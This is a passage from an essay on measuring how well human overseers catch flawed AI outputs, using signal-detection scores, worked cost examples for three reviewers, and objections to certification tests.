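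The report for Reviewer A's original test of 200 outputs would look like this. The intervals account for the choice of outputs but not for differences between overseers, because the test had only one overseer.

| | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| d' | 1.81 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| c | 0.38 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| AUROC2 | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
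| Verdicts right at high confidence | 93% | 87% to 97% |
| Verdicts right at medium confidence | 85% | 73% to 92% |
| Verdicts right at low confidence | 65% | 48% to 79% |

Reviewer A expressed confidence in three verbal grades, so the last three rows show how often A was right at each grade. Checking whether A is overconfident would require percentages instead.

### What the scores mean at work

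Employers can use the number of flaws an overseer misses and the number of good outputs the overseer holds back, but few will know how to interpret a d' of 1.81. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of them are flawed, and the reviewers' rates are the same as in the test.

| | Flawed outputs accepted (of 200) | Sound outputs rejected (of 9,800) | Rejections that are justified | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
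|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60 | 980 | 1 in 8 | 0.7% |
| Reviewer B | 120 | 245 | 1 in 4 | 1.2% |
| Reviewer C | 20 | 1,470 | 1 in 9 | 0.2% |
| Approves everything | 200 | 0 | None made | 2.0% |

Reviewer A catches 140 of the 200 flaws, but only 140 of A's 1,120 rejections are justified. A colleague who deals with the rejected work might conclude that A is careless, but the low ratio is mostly due to how rare the flaws are.

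The best choice depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a false alarm. If it does less than about three times as much, approving everything does the least harm. Between three and 12 times, Reviewer B is best, and above 12 times, Reviewer C is. Reviewer A is never the best choice at their present cut-off. Including the reviewers' pay, which this calculation leaves out, would make approving everything look better.

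Given the intervals for Reviewer A's two rates, the number of flaws that get through could plausibly be from 36 to 91, and the number of sound outputs rejected from about 610 to 1,530. A also took the test when 20% of outputs were flawed, and people tend to demand more evidence before rejecting an output when flaws are rarer. If A's criterion rose by 1 while d' stayed the same, about 137 flaws would get through instead of 60, and A would reject only about 110 sound outputs. An employer should therefore replace the test rates with rates from the planted flaws in step 7 as soon as there are enough planted flaws.

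### Objections to a standard test

People may behave differently in a test than at work. The FDA warns that readers in a study know no patient's treatment depends on their answers, and that they may notice how common disease is in the study and adjust their answers to match. The effect on results is hard to predict, because overseers may take more care when observed or less care when nothing is at stake. Planting flaws in overseers' ordinary work avoids most of the problem if they can't tell that the flaws were planted. Comparisons between two interfaces are also less vulnerable, since the artificial conditions affect both.

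A pass mark would cause problems because people would train for the test. If the mark were a hit rate of 80%, Reviewer A could reach it by rejecting more outputs, but would then reject 17% of sound outputs instead of 10%. Someone with no ability to tell good outputs from bad could reach it by rejecting 80% of outputs at random. The pass mark would therefore have to be based on both error rates, or on d'.

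Even then, an overseer whose true d' is exactly at the pass mark will pass about half the time. If a regulator required the whole 95% interval to lie above a d' of 1.5, an overseer taking a test as precise as Reviewer A's would need a true d' of about 2.2 to have an 80% chance of passing.

Overseers could also memorise the test outputs. The FDA recommends that companies reusing test scans draw cases at random from a growing collection, limit how often each is used, retire outdated ones, and keep developers from accessing them. These steps would stop overseers from memorising answers, but not from practising only the kinds of flaw that tend to appear. Testers can make that harder by regularly adding new kinds of flaw and reporting the hit rate for each kind separately.

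A single d' can hide a blind spot, so some researchers will object that one scale of evidence is too simple for work like checking a legal brief. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on any theory of evidence. If the model fits badly, testers can drop d' and c and still report how many flaws of each kind the overseer caught, but they could no longer predict what happens when the overseer becomes stricter or more lenient.

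Detecting a flaw also prevents harm only if the overseer can act on it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options" that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the organisation acted on only half of Reviewer A's justified rejections, 130 of the 200 flaws would cause harm instead of 60. Testers should therefore follow up on some rejections to see whether anything changed.

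Gaube and colleagues describe a further danger, which is that organisations shift the blame for failures onto individual overseers who had little power to prevent them. A certificate could make this worse, because an employer could point to the overseer's good score after an accident. A certificate should therefore name the interface, workload and powers the overseer had during the test, and should lapse when these change.

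The most practical objection to testing overseers is that employers might do more good by spending the money on changing the workflow. Asking a second person to settle disagreements with the AI improved accuracy in all ten of Berger and colleagues' datasets, with no need to measure anyone's d'. Benk and Miller likewise argue for designing interfaces that keep people's standards of evidence stable.

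This is a good argument against testing every individual, but not against all testing. Benk and Miller could see the shift in people's standards only because they measured c. Employers who redesign a workflow need the same measurements to find out whether the new version helps people catch more flaws or only makes them reject more outputs. A single comparison using a group of overseers is often enough. It is cheaper than certifying each person and works with less reliable measures.

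A low score can also show what to change. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If overseers miss a flaw because the screen doesn't show the data that would reveal it, training them will not help. Testers can check whether missing data is the cause by giving it to some overseers and seeing whether d' rises.
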